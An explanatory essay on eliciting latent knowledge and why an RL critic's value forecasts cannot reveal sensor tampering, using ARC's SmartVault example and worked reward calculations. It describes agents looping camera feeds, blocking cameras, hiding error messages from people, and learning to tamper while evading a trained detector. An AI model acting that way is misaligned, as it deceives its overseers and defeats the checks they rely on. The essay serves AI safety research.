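# Why value forecasts cannot flag sensor tampering in eliciting latent knowledge

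## The diamond vault, the agent and its critic

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A machine-learning model can use a fact internally without showing it in its output. Researchers call such facts latent knowledge, and ELK is the problem of how to train the model to report them, even when nobody can check the report. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an alignment theory group. Their main case is sensor tampering, which means making sensor readings look normal when something is wrong.

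Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing. Many such agents include a critic, which forecasts how much reward is still to come. The agent already outputs this forecast as a number, which raises the question of whether a person could use it to tell that the agent is about to fool its cameras. Answering that requires some understanding of ARC's scenario and of what a critic computes.

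### The SmartVault

The scenario is a deliberate caricature. Someone owns a diamond and keeps it in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. The right combination of actuator movements can stop even a very sophisticated robbery, but the owner does not know how to find it and can only watch the room through a camera. So the owner builds an AI system to run the actuators.

The system's central component is a predictor. It takes the camera's footage so far and a sequence of actions the system might carry out, and forecasts what the camera would show if it did. People watch the forecast video and judge whether the outcome is good. Another model learns to predict those judgments, and a search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks one whose forecast video looks good.

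People judge the video because they often cannot judge the plan. A few plans are simple enough to follow, but many are long strings of actuator commands that people cannot understand, and these may well include the ones that would stop a clever thief. Judging the video lets the owner use such plans anyway, since the owner only has to recognise a good result.

A search powerful enough to find an obscure defence can also find an obscure way to swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera. The forecast video for such a plan shows a diamond on its pedestal, so people approve it. No part of the system has to be hostile for this to happen, because the search selects plans whose forecast videos people will like.

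Take a small version. A thief is on the way and the system has two plans. It can bolt the door, in which case the thief gives up and the diamond stays where it is. Or it can loop the camera feed, so that the screen replays old footage while the thief walks in and carries the diamond off. The owner wants the diamond to be in the vault; call that the intended state. Only the bolted door preserves it, yet the forecast videos for the two plans look the same. (Christiano and colleagues discuss installing more cameras, and they do not want to rely on it.)

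### What the predictor knows and how to ask

Once the feed is looping, the camera no longer shows the room. A predictor that did not account for the loop would wrongly forecast video of an empty pedestal, because the thief has the diamond. If the predictor correctly forecasts a diamond on the screen, something in its computation must reflect the loop. This is why Christiano and colleagues find it intuitive that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They put "knows" in quotation marks, but whether the diamond is still on the pedestal is an ordinary question about the outside world. People can understand it without any theory of what the system is trying to do or whether it is lying.

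If people could ask the predictor that question and trust the answer, a "no" would be enough for them to throw out the looped feed, even if they didn't understand how the loop worked.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers only clear cases of this kind. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one has plainly robbed the vault. The report leaves aside cases where the right answer is much less clear, such as someone replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years. A proposed solution fails only if the model understands the question and gives an unambiguously wrong answer while knowing better.

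To get answers out of the predictor, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers adding a reporter, a second output of the same network that is meant to answer questions in human language. The reporter shares the computation in which the predictor works out what is happening. The obvious way to train it is on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the actuators, people can see everything that happens from the video and the actions, and any tampering is too clumsy to miss. People label these cases with confidence, and the reporter learns to match their labels. The hope is that it will keep answering honestly when the plans become too complicated for people to follow.

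This training could produce two different reporters. The first, the direct translator, reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the world. Suppose the predictor records what occupies each point in space, while people think in terms such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and outputs the human phrase that fits its position. The second, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the actions and the forecast video, and outputs that conclusion.

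Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" in three cases.

| What the system does | Where the diamond is | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolts the door | In the vault | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves the door open, camera working | With the thief | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Loops the feed in a way that people cannot detect | With the thief | Diamond | No | Yes |

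The reporters agree on easy cases like the first two rows, so both get the same score in training. If a person labels a case wrongly, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better than the direct translator. Adding cases like the third row to the training data would not help if the labels came from people watching the video, since they would write "yes".

Training might not produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would find. But they want a method that works in the worst case, however the predictor reasons internally, so one plausible way to fail is enough to make them look for another proposal. In the report, Christiano puts the odds that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%. If the reporter does turn out to be a human simulator, questioning it does not help the owner, because the search can again choose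 the looped feed and the reporter will answer that the diamond is still there.

### An agent that learns from reward

An agent trained end to end can replace the predictor and the search. One network takes in sensor readings, outputs actuator commands, and improves by trial and error. It produces no separate forecast video for anyone to inspect. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each situation.

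The agent receives a reward after each step, which here lasts an hour. The reward is 1 if the camera picture shows the diamond on its pedestal during that hour and 0 if it does not. The owner might compute this with an image classifier or have people look at the pictures. In both cases, the number the agent receives is called the measured reward. The owner meant it to track the intended state, but it is based on the picture.

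An agent that cared only about the next hour would make a poor guard, so reinforcement learning looks at the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the coming hour, r₂ is the reward for the hour after that, and γ (gamma) is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the coming hour counts in full, the next at 0.9, the one after at 0.81, and so on. If the camera shows the diamond in every future hour, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it shows the diamond for two more hours and an empty pedestal from then on, the return is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

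Nobody can know the return in advance, since it depends on thieves and on luck. What one can ask for is its average, and this is what a value function gives: for each situation s, the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows policy π,

v(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π].

The value of a situation depends on the policy. Suppose a thief is standing at the unbolted door. Under a policy that always throws the bolt in time, this situation is worth 10. Under a policy that does nothing, it is worth 1.9 if the thief needs two hours to reach the pedestal and the camera keeps working. Under a policy that does one or the other with equal chance, it is worth the average, 5.95.

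The true value function is rarely available, so the agent has a critic that learns to estimate it. The critic's estimates are called value forecasts. Training uses them to adjust the policy, making an action more likely in similar situations when it turns out better than forecast and less likely when it turns out worse.

### How the critic learns

One way to train a critic is to record its forecast, wait for the whole future to play out, and then correct the forecast towards the sum of the discounted rewards. This is far too slow for a vault that runs for years. Temporal-difference (TD) learning avoids the wait by correcting each forecast using the next one.

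Sutton (1988) explained temporal-difference (TD) learning with a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast chance of rain is higher on Tuesday than on Monday. A conventional method waits until Saturday, then raises or lowers all the week's forecasts depending on whether it rained. A TD method raises the forecast for days like Monday as early as Tuesday. Sutton and Tanner call this "learning a guess from a guess" in *TD Networks*.

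The same trick works for returns because the return from now is the coming reward plus the discounted return from the next step. So if the critic's forecasts are right, each of them should equal, on average, the next reward plus 0.9 times the next forecast. Where the two sides differ, the critic has an error to correct. Writing V for the critic's forecast, s for the present situation, s′ for the one that follows and r for the reward in between, the update is

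new V(s) = V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where α (alpha) is a small number that sets how far the forecast moves at each correction.

For example, suppose a thief is at the door and the agent has started to throw the bolt. The critic, only partly trained, forecasts a return of 6. An hour later the door is bolted, the camera has shown the diamond throughout, and the agent has received its reward of 1. The critic now forecasts 8. Its earlier forecast should therefore have been nearer to 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, so the error is 8.2 − 6 = 2.2. With α = 0.1, the critic raises its forecast for the original situation by a tenth of the error, to 6.22.

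The forecast of 8 for the bolted door is itself too low. If the door is still bolted an hour later and the reward is again 1, the target is again 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, and the forecast rises from 8 to 8.02. It keeps rising toward 10, the only number that equals 1 plus 0.9 times itself, and the forecast for the thief at the door rises with it. Updates of this kind provably converge to the true value function if the policy is fixed, the critic stores a separate number for each situation, the agent keeps visiting every situation, and the step size α shrinks in a suitable way. A critic built from a large neural network has no such guarantee in general, although in practice such critics often learn well enough to be useful.

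### Could the forecast be the alarm?

ARC's scenario has no critic, but Christiano and colleagues considered the possibility. In a footnote on the search procedure, they say that for simplicity the reader can imagine a brute-force search, but that a more interesting system might train a value function or a policy, or run a tree search with learned heuristics. They note that each of these would be another learned model, and that in practice they would care about eliciting latent knowledge from each one. They leave this complication out because they do not believe it changes the basic picture. In a later footnote, they say that the problem statement applies almost word for word to "model-free" agents, which learn to act without a separate model of the world, and to any other system trained by gradient descent, as long as it has picked up some knowledge that helps it do well in training.

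The first of these footnotes gives no reason for the belief that the situation stays the same, and a reader might understandably doubt it. A predictor that forecasts video shows people an image of the diamond, which tampering can corrupt. A critic instead gives them a single number that sums up how the agent's future will go. People can read that number without a reporter, so the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator does not seem to arise.

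The critic's forecast can also fall before the camera shows anything wrong. In the earlier example where the thief needs two hours and the policy does nothing, the diamond is still on the screen in the first hour and the reward is 1, as on a quiet night. But a well-trained critic that can detect the thief forecasts about 1.9, whereas on a quiet night, with thieves rare, it would forecast close to 10. An owner who had set an alarm to ring whenever the forecast fell below, say, 5 would hear it in time to call the police.

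When the agent loops the feed, the diamond is also about to leave the vault, partly because of what the agent did. The owner wants the alarm to ring then too, but it will ring only if the critic's forecast falls.

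## What a value forecast predicts, and why tampering can leave it high

If the loop works and the critic is accurate, the forecast does not fall. The argument has four steps.

1. Training fits the critic to measured reward.
2. Measured reward depends on the world only through the sensor readings.
3. Successful tampering keeps the readings good.
4. So an accurate critic forecasts a high return for successful tampering.

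The argument holds even if the critic has all the information it needs about the loop, the thief, the door and the cable behind the camera. Training rewards the critic for using that information to predict what the screen will show.

### Measured reward and intended reward

The TD update moves the critic's forecast towards r + γV(s′). The second term is the critic's own discounted forecast for the next state, so r is the only term that comes from outside the critic.

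*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how the reward is computed when developers have turned human feedback into a reward function. A computer program takes in observations of the environment and computes the reward, which is then stored in computer memory for use in training. In the vault, the observation is the camera picture and the program is the image classifier, so the diamond affects the reward only by affecting the picture.

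Write s for the full state of the world, including the diamond, the thief and the cable. Write O(s) for the camera picture in that state, and R for the function that turns a picture into a reward. The measured reward is then R(O(s)), and the value function is

v(s) = E[R(O(s₁)) + γR(O(s₂)) + γ²R(O(s₃)) + … | start in s, follow π],

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the states in the coming hours. The owner had a different reward in mind. Call it R\*(s), the intended reward, which is 1 when the diamond is in the vault and 0 when it is not. Its expected return is

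w(s) = E[R\*(s₁) + γR\*(s₂) + γ²R\*(s₃) + … | start in s, follow π].

The critic learns v, but the owner wants to know w. While the camera works, R(O(s)) equals R\*(s), so v and w agree. Looping the feed changes what the camera shows for a given state of the room. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) models this possibility by letting the agent influence the function O.

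*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of test worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells. Every world has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which captures what the designers want and which the agent never observes. Leike and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect reward quite well, but they did badly on the performance function in the worlds where it differs from the reward function. The researchers expected this because neither agent has a mechanism for handling a reward function that omits part of what the designers want.

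Leike and colleagues could write down the performance function R\* because they had programmed the environment. They point out that in real applications R\* exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants, and that neither the designer nor the agent has access to it. The critic therefore can't be trained on R\* in those applications.

A simulator is therefore an exception to step 2. Its programmer can read the diamond's position from memory and base the agent's reward on it, whatever the simulated camera shows. A critic trained on this reward would learn w, and its forecast would drop sharply when the agent looped the feed. Whether the forecast would also drop in a real vault depends on how well the critic generalises.

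### The bolt and the loop

We can put numbers on the two plans, keeping the discount of 0.9 and the maximum return of 10. To keep the sums short, we assume that each plan succeeds or fails before the first picture and that nothing changes afterwards.

This time the bolt keeps the diamond in the vault with probability 0.95. If the bolt fails, the thief takes the diamond and the camera shows an empty pedestal every hour from then on. The value of bolting the door is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5.

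Looping the feed is certain to lose the diamond. The screen still shows the diamond with probability 0.99 and shows the empty pedestal otherwise, so the value of looping is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9.

| Plan | Chance that the diamond stays | Chance that the screen shows a diamond | Value by measured reward | Value by the real diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt the door | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
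| Loop the feed | 0 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 0 |

An alarm set to ring below 5 stays silent for both plans. The agent also has a reason to choose the loop, which is worth 0.4 more by the only reward it receives. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a proof with the same structure, in which the agent can take an action called REWIRE that guarantees every future reward equals a fixed number. Under the proof's assumptions, REWIRE gives a strictly higher return than any course of events without tampering. The loop changes the camera rather than the reward itself, but the calculation is the same. A guaranteed reward of 1 every hour gives 10, and an honest guard who sometimes loses to a thief averages less.

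Tampering can get past the alarm even if it doesn't last forever. If the loop runs for n hours and the screen then shows the empty pedestal permanently, the return is 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). That gives 1.9 for two hours, 5.2 for seven hours and 9.2 for a full day. So even if someone is certain to discover the loop after a day, the return is nearly as high as on a quiet night.

Discounting less fixes this part of the problem. With γ = 0.99, the maximum return is 100 and the day-long loop is worth about 21, so an alarm set at half the maximum would go off. A value forecast can therefore expose tampering that someone will later discover, as long as the hours after the discovery carry enough weight, but it can't expose a loop that nobody ever discovers.

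### Why no threshold separates them

The loop's value is higher than the bolt's, so perhaps the owner should worry about forecasts that are too high. An alarm that goes off above 9.7 would flag the loop but not the bolt.

But suppose the owner fits a better bolt that holds with probability 0.99. Bolting the door is then also worth 9.9, because under either plan the agent receives 1 in every hour with probability 0.99 and 0 in every hour with probability 0.01. The alarm would therefore also ring when the guard had become better at the job.

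The proof of the general result starts with two situations, s and s′, from which the sequence of future measured rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … has the same distribution.

- The return G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … is a function of that sequence, so G has the same distribution from s as from s′.
- Two quantities with the same distribution have the same expectation, so v(s) = v(s′).

Any rule that looks only at the value must treat the two situations alike, whether it rings for low values, high values or some band in between. (Equal values do not even require equal distributions. It is enough for the average reward to match at each step.)

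The owner of the SmartVault cannot tell whether a forecast of 9.9 reflects a trick with the camera or a brilliant use of the actuators, because the owner does not know how good an honest plan can be. If the owner knew that the best available defence was a bolt that holds 95 per cent of the time, a forecast of 9.9 would be suspicious.

The proof also doesn't rule out alarms that use other information. An owner who sees the agent sending commands to the camera cable has a good reason to stop it, but that warning comes from the commands, not the value forecast.

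### Greater accuracy does not help

A low forecast for the loop would warn the owner, but training would correct it like any other error. Suppose the loop is already running successfully and the critic, by luck, forecasts a return of 0. An hour later the screen has shown a diamond and the agent has received a reward of 1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, so with α = 0.1 the forecast rises to 0.1. If the loop keeps running, the forecast keeps climbing towards 10. A critic with little experience of tampering might still give a low forecast, depending on how it generalises.

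An experiment in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) shows something similar happening during learning. The paper defines reward hacking as a policy change that raises the observed return but lowers the intended return. Replacing the bolt with the loop fits this definition, since it raises the observed return from 9.5 to 9.9 and lowers the intended return from 9.5 to 0.

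Opryshko and colleagues' method screens the agent's new experiences before the agent learns from them. It trains one copy of the agent with the new experience and another without it, then scores both policies using the agent's current reward model and value function, or critic. If including the experience lowers the score, the method discards it. They also tested a simplified variant, which compares the policy before and after a single training step, in a gridworld where the agent should push a box upwards but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious bonus of 5. The variant did not reliably prevent the hacking. They explain that the policy changes only once the critic assigns a higher value to the new behaviour, "at which point both the critic and reward model already endorse it".

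The full method, which relies on a learned value function, prevented the hacking only when it had early experience known to contain no hacking. Without that experience, it did no better than an unprotected agent. The method needs this experience because it looks many training steps ahead and scores the result with estimates that the agent formed before it learned from the hack. Its success is therefore not a clear counterexample to the argument that value forecasts cannot flag tampering.

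Another of their gridworlds is closer to the looped camera. The agent has to water tomatoes, but a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. Here the method reduced hacking only when Opryshko and colleagues supplemented the value function with a model of the world that tracked which tomatoes were really wet, regardless of the bucket's effect.

### A person who visits the vault

To see whether step 2 depends on having a cheap camera, suppose the owner hires an inspector to set the reward instead. Every hour, the inspector walks into the vault, looks at the diamond's pedestal and enters a 1 or a 0.

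The number an inspector types is still a reading. It depends on what she believes about the diamond after looking, so she will type 1 for a glass copy if she cannot tell it from the real thing. Christiano and colleagues count a person who visits the vault as one kind of sensor. They worry most about the case in which the SmartVault, probably acting with other AI systems, incapacitates the visitor and writes her report itself.

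*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback when people have a limited view of what happens. In this kind of training, people compare examples of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learns to produce what they prefer. In the paper's model, a person sees only observations, forms a belief about what really happened, and prefers whichever behaviour has the higher expected return under that belief. Any course of events therefore has an apparent return, the one the person expects given what they saw, as well as its actual return. The paper proves that if a given state always produces the same observation, and people supply unlimited comparisons, then a policy that maximises the apparent return is optimal by the standard learned in training.

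Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that tries to install software, fails, and can hide the error messages. A person who sees no errors cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or left the system alone. If she takes the optimistic view, the assistant learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues measure her overestimate by subtracting the true return from the apparent one. For a person who trusts the screen while a successful loop is running, the apparent return is 10 and the true return is 0, so the overestimate is 10, the largest possible.

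Lang and colleagues find an exception when the person knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about how the environment works. The apparent and true returns then agree on average, and she could estimate how well the policy does without observing anything. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and the alarm would still be of no use, since an owner with that knowledge would already know about the loop.

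With the inspector visiting, looping the camera alone no longer earns any reward, so the agent would have to fool her too. Suppose it can leave a glass copy on the pedestal that fools her permanently with probability 0.6 and fails at once otherwise. This plan has a value of 6, and the agent does better to bolt the door. The visits have made the diamond safer by lowering the value of tampering. But a forecast of 6 is no easier to interpret than before, because an honest agent with a worn bolt that holds 60 per cent of the time also has a value of 6. And if the copy fools her with probability 0.99, the value of tampering is back up to 9.9.

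An agent can learn its goal from a person's behaviour instead of treating the inspector's number as the goal, but its evidence about what she wants still has to come through sensors. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) takes this approach, and some people argued that it would remove the incentive to corrupt the observations. *CIRL Wireheading* (tom4everitt, 2017) gives a counterexample with two states. In one, the agent observes its supervisor correctly. In the other, its observations are corrupted, so when the supervisor tries to leave, the agent observes her taking the opposite action. The agent assumes that its observations are sound unless it has evidence against them, so it concludes that she prefers the corrupted state and stays there.

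### One number fits many futures

A value forecast also leaves out most of what the agent expects to happen. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) ran into this problem in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* when they tried to explain agents' actions by the futures the agents expected. Many agents learn Q-values, which estimate the expected return from taking an action now and following the policy afterwards. (The 9.5 and 9.9 above are Q-values for bolting and looping.) Yau and colleagues set out to show that nobody can in general recover the expected future from these numbers after training.

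The proof uses a task that lasts two moves, with no discounting. The first move takes the agent to an upper or a lower node and gives no reward. At each node, one of the two available moves gives a reward of 2 and the other gives 1. A fully trained agent chooses the reward of 2 at either node, so going up and going down both have a Q-value of 2. Someone who sees only that Q-value cannot tell which route the agent expects to take.

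The theorem is limited to tasks with more than one optimal policy, as in this example. Even in those tasks, a person with every Q-value and an accurate simulator of the environment could follow the highest-valued action from state to state and see where it led. The vault's owner has no such simulator, and with one could look up the diamond directly. The bolt and the loop are not tied in the base example, but a forecast of 9.9 still fits both the loop and the better bolt.

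Yau and colleagues propose learning a second quantity, which they call a belief map, alongside the Q-values. For each state and action, the map forecasts how often the agent will visit every other state, with later visits discounted. It learns by the same kind of update as the Q-values, except that it counts visits where the Q-value adds up rewards. For the vault, with one visit per hour, the map would look like this:

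| Condition during the hour | Discounted hours after bolting | Discounted hours after looping |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in the vault, diamond on the screen | 9.5 | 0 |
| Diamond gone, diamond on the screen | 0 | 9.9 |
| Diamond gone, empty pedestal on the screen | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The Q-value for each column is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the measured reward for its row (1, 1 and 0). This gives 9.5 and 9.9. The first two rows mean very different things to the owner, but they have the same reward, so the Q-value depends only on their total.

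Yau and colleagues prove that the map and the Q-values stay consistent throughout training if the agent stores both in tables that start at zero. This guarantee does not hold for neural networks, but they report that the method still works well in their two tests, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a taxi to collect and deliver a passenger. In a table-based version of the taxi task, comparing the maps for the best and second-best actions revealed two different, equally good routes, which the Q-values alone could not have shown.

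The map has to be kept during training because it is meant to record what the agent learned to expect. Running the finished agent many times and counting where it goes would mean letting the agent lose some diamonds from the vault, and the counts could differ from what the critic had learned. In blackjack, for instance, Yau and colleagues trained an agent on a small, fixed set of past games. Its map showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust, which explained why it stopped taking cards so early.

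A belief map helps the owner only if its states include the diamond's position. If the states are camera pictures, the first two rows of the table merge into a single row, "diamond on the screen", where looping gets 9.9. Yau and colleagues say their method best suits small problems whose states are easy to display. For larger problems, they suggest building the map from concepts that people and the model share, but they leave that to future work.

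It is also unclear whether losing the diamond is an "intended outcome". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by a counterfactual test. An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome for some alternative action would make the alternative just as good for the agent. Suppose the agent loops the feed, and the alternative is to do nothing. If doing nothing were guaranteed to keep a diamond on the screen, it would be at least as good as looping, so the agent intends the picture. If doing nothing were guaranteed to lose the diamond, it would be no better than it was without the guarantee, so the theft is a side effect by this test. The owner needs to know about side effects too, so the belief map is more useful here because it includes every state the agent expects to reach, wanted or not.

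### Forecasting the whole distribution of returns

The critics discussed so far forecast only the expected return, but others forecast the whole distribution of possible returns. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates the difference with two policies that have the same expected return but different distributions.

In the vault example, suppose the agent can lower a steel shutter that is certain to stop the thief but hides the pedestal from the camera for the first hour. The return is then always 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. A bolt that holds nine times in ten has a 0.9 chance of a return of 10 and a 0.1 chance of a return of 0, so its expected return is also 9. An ordinary critic outputs 9 for both plans, but a distributional critic can tell them apart, which is useful if the owner wants to avoid risk.

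*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) showed how to train such a critic and reported the best results of the time on a number of Atari games. In its central equation, the return from now has the same distribution as the coming reward plus the discounted return from the next step. This is the ordinary recursion without the averaging, and it uses the same measured rewards.

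The extra detail in a distributional forecast therefore does not show whether the diamond is still there. By the first line of the proof above, two situations with the same distribution of future measured rewards have the same distribution of returns, and so the same average return. For both the loop and the better bolt, a perfect distributional critic outputs 10 with probability 0.99 and 0 with probability 0.01. Even a critic that forecast the rewards hour by hour, without adding them up, would give the same forecast for both.

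Bellemare and colleagues stress that their distribution describes the randomness of the agent's interactions with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment itself. Its spread therefore does not measure doubt about whether the camera can be trusted. For a loop that never failed, the distribution would have no spread and would put all its probability on a return of 10.

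## What a trained critic would forecast for tampered cameras

The argument so far depends on the critic being accurate. A real critic is usually a neural network trained on limited experience, and its forecast for a looped feed could be far from 9.9. If the forecast were far too low, the owner would get a warning. How likely that is depends on whether the agent tampered during training and whether tampering was rewarded.

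### Tampering that paid off in training

If the agent has looped the feed many times and collected the reward, the critic has plenty of examples to learn from, so we should expect a high forecast. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a paper from DeepMind, describes an early test bed for this kind of behaviour, a 3D simulator in which physical objects store the agent's reward. A normal simulator passes the reward to the agent through a channel that the agent cannot tamper with. In REALab, a program writes the reward by setting the distance between two blocks, and the agent learns from whatever distance it reads a moment later. Pushing one block falsifies the next reading, and pushing the other falsifies every reading from then on.

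Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, set agents to collect apples in this world. Small apples are worth 1. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, and taking it ends the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the reward written and the reward read ever differed by more than 10. An agent that learned Q-values from the blocks tampered in 78 per cent of episodes and collected a true return of only 1.0 on average. A comparison agent that received the true rewards directly collected 14.8. (It still knocked the blocks out of place in 6 per cent of episodes.)

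The tampering agent's observed returns were roughly 300 times the normal scale. Q-values that fitted those returns would have been far too high for a room with some apples in it, so somebody reading the forecasts could have noticed. The false reward was far larger than any honest one because the agent can push a block a long way. In the vault, by contrast, the reward never exceeds 1 an hour, and a perfect guard and a perfect loop both reach the same maximum return of 10.

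*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a gridworld called Camera Dropbox that is closer to the vault. An agent and two boxes are on a four-by-four grid, with a hole in one corner and a camera pointed at the hole. The agent gets 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step, for up to 50 steps. The designers want it to deliver one box, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But the agent can first block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

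They solved this world with value iteration, which computes the value of every state by working backwards from the end of the episode. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera. They also trained a neural network with PPO, an algorithm that normally trains a critic alongside the policy. Averaged over ten runs, ordinary PPO also converged on blocking the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final hacking rate in their released data as 91.5 per cent.

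Here a value forecast could have warned of tampering. Delivering one box earns at most 0.99, while blocking the camera and delivering both earns at least 1.5, since the penalty for 50 steps is only 0.5. An accurate forecast above 1 at the start of an episode therefore means there is some chance of delivering both boxes, which requires blocking the camera. The forecast works as a warning because the designers know the maximum reward for honest behaviour, which the SmartVault's owner doesn't know.

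### Tampering that people caught and punished

Now suppose that someone checks the vault just after the agent starts a loop, and discovers it with probability p. Discovery brings a penalty of 20 and no further reward. If nobody discovers the loop, it runs for good and the return is 10. (To keep the sum simple, the loop itself never breaks down.) The value of looping is then

10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p.

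| Chance of discovery | Value of looping | Alarm set to ring below 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −14 | Rings |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | Rings |
| 0.1 | 7 | Silent |
| 0.01 | 9.7 | Silent |

A critic trained on enough of these cases forecasts −14 for a clumsy loop, which gives the owner a clear warning. But the critic has learned to predict the risk of getting caught. For a loop that people discover one time in a hundred, it forecasts 9.7, which is higher than its forecast of 9.5 for bolting the door.

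The low forecasts are also less useful than they look. The alarm rings only when the chance of discovery is above 1 in 6, but the loop's forecast is higher than the bolt's only when that chance is below 1 in 60. So if the bolt works, an agent that picks the plan with the higher forecast will never pick a loop that sets off the alarm. If the bolt is broken and doing nothing is worth 1.9, the agent would choose a loop with a 0.25 chance of discovery, worth 2.5, and the alarm would ring, but it would also have rung if the agent had done nothing.

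Larger penalties help up to a point. When p is 0.01, a penalty above 40 makes the bolt the better plan, and a penalty above 490 pushes the forecast for the loop below 5. Repeated checks help too. If every hour brings a 1 in 100 chance of discovery, the value of looping solves

v = 0.99(1 + 0.9v) − 0.01 × 20,

which gives about 7.2. That is enough to make the agent bolt the door, although the alarm stays silent for a loop that somebody is certain to find eventually. Neither measure does anything about a loop that nobody can discover.

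A less discerning critic could give better warnings. Suppose half the loops in training had a 0.8 chance of discovery, the other half were subtler and had a 0.01 chance, and the critic's inputs did not distinguish them. The critic would forecast the average, −2.15, for both kinds, so the subtle loops would trigger the alarm too. If its inputs did distinguish them, the critic would learn that the subtle loops are worth 9.7, and they would no longer trigger the alarm.

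The chance of discovery can also fall as the agent learns. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering with the blocks, penalised the agent according to the detector's output, and ended the episode whenever the detector gave tampering a probability above 0.5. The detector caught every episode that contained tampering by an agent that had trained without it. An agent that trained against it still tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent of all episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. This agent turned back and forth between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time, instead of moving one block to where it wanted it.

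Similar arithmetic applies to language-model training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on coding problems where it could cheat by overwriting the function that runs the tests. They simulated a monitor that classified 90 per cent of answers correctly and made its mistakes at random. With this monitor, cheating had an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Training against such monitors produced results in line with the expected values.

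### One picture or the whole history

If the agent never tampered with the cameras during training, the critic's forecast for looped camera footage depends on how it generalises from nights without tampering. The critic's inputs are the first limit on how it can generalise.

A critic that receives only the current picture gets the same input from a looped feed as from a quiet night, so it must give the same forecast, near 10. Punishing loops in training would barely change that forecast. Suppose 1% of the hours that show a diamond on the screen come from loops worth −14, and the rest are worth 10. If the critic learns from complete returns, its forecast for that picture is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−14) = 9.76.

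A critic that also receives the earlier pictures and the agent's actions has more evidence. It receives pictures of the thief walking up to an unbolted door, then the command to the camera cable, then a picture in which nothing moves. On nights without tampering, a thief at an unbolted door soon led to an empty pedestal, so the critic might well forecast 1.9 or less. This is the most favourable case for the owner, because the alarm would ring the first time the agent tried a loop.

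Critics for language models usually have this kind of input. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines the critic as a function of the prompt and all the text produced so far. If the reward comes from a learned model that scores the finished answer, every earlier step has a reward of 0 and there is no discounting, so the critic's forecast at each word is the expected final score. Someone could track this forecast through an answer and look for the point where it jumps. But the final score is still measured reward, and having the whole history just helps the critic forecast it.

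The favourable case also tends not to last if the agent keeps learning. With the earlier step size of 0.1 and a separate number stored for each situation, a forecast that starts at 0 for a running loop rises to 10 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) after n hours. It passes 5 after 69 hours, so the alarm would stop after just under three days. A neural network could take much more or much less time.

### Freezing the critic

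The owner could stop updating the critic once the honest training is over. Its forecast for the loop would then stay at whatever value the critic had generalised to. If that value was low, the alarm would keep working for that loop.

If the agent keeps improving its plans using the frozen forecasts, it will tend to find situations that the critic overrates. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on Game24, an arithmetic puzzle, that held a trained critic fixed and adjusted the model to raise the critic's score. This helped at first, but between training steps 250 and 1,500 the critic's value climbed from about 3 to over 80, while the true success rate on the same puzzles fell from 78 per cent to zero. The critic's values are logits, so 3 stands for a success probability of about 95 per cent and 80 for near certainty.

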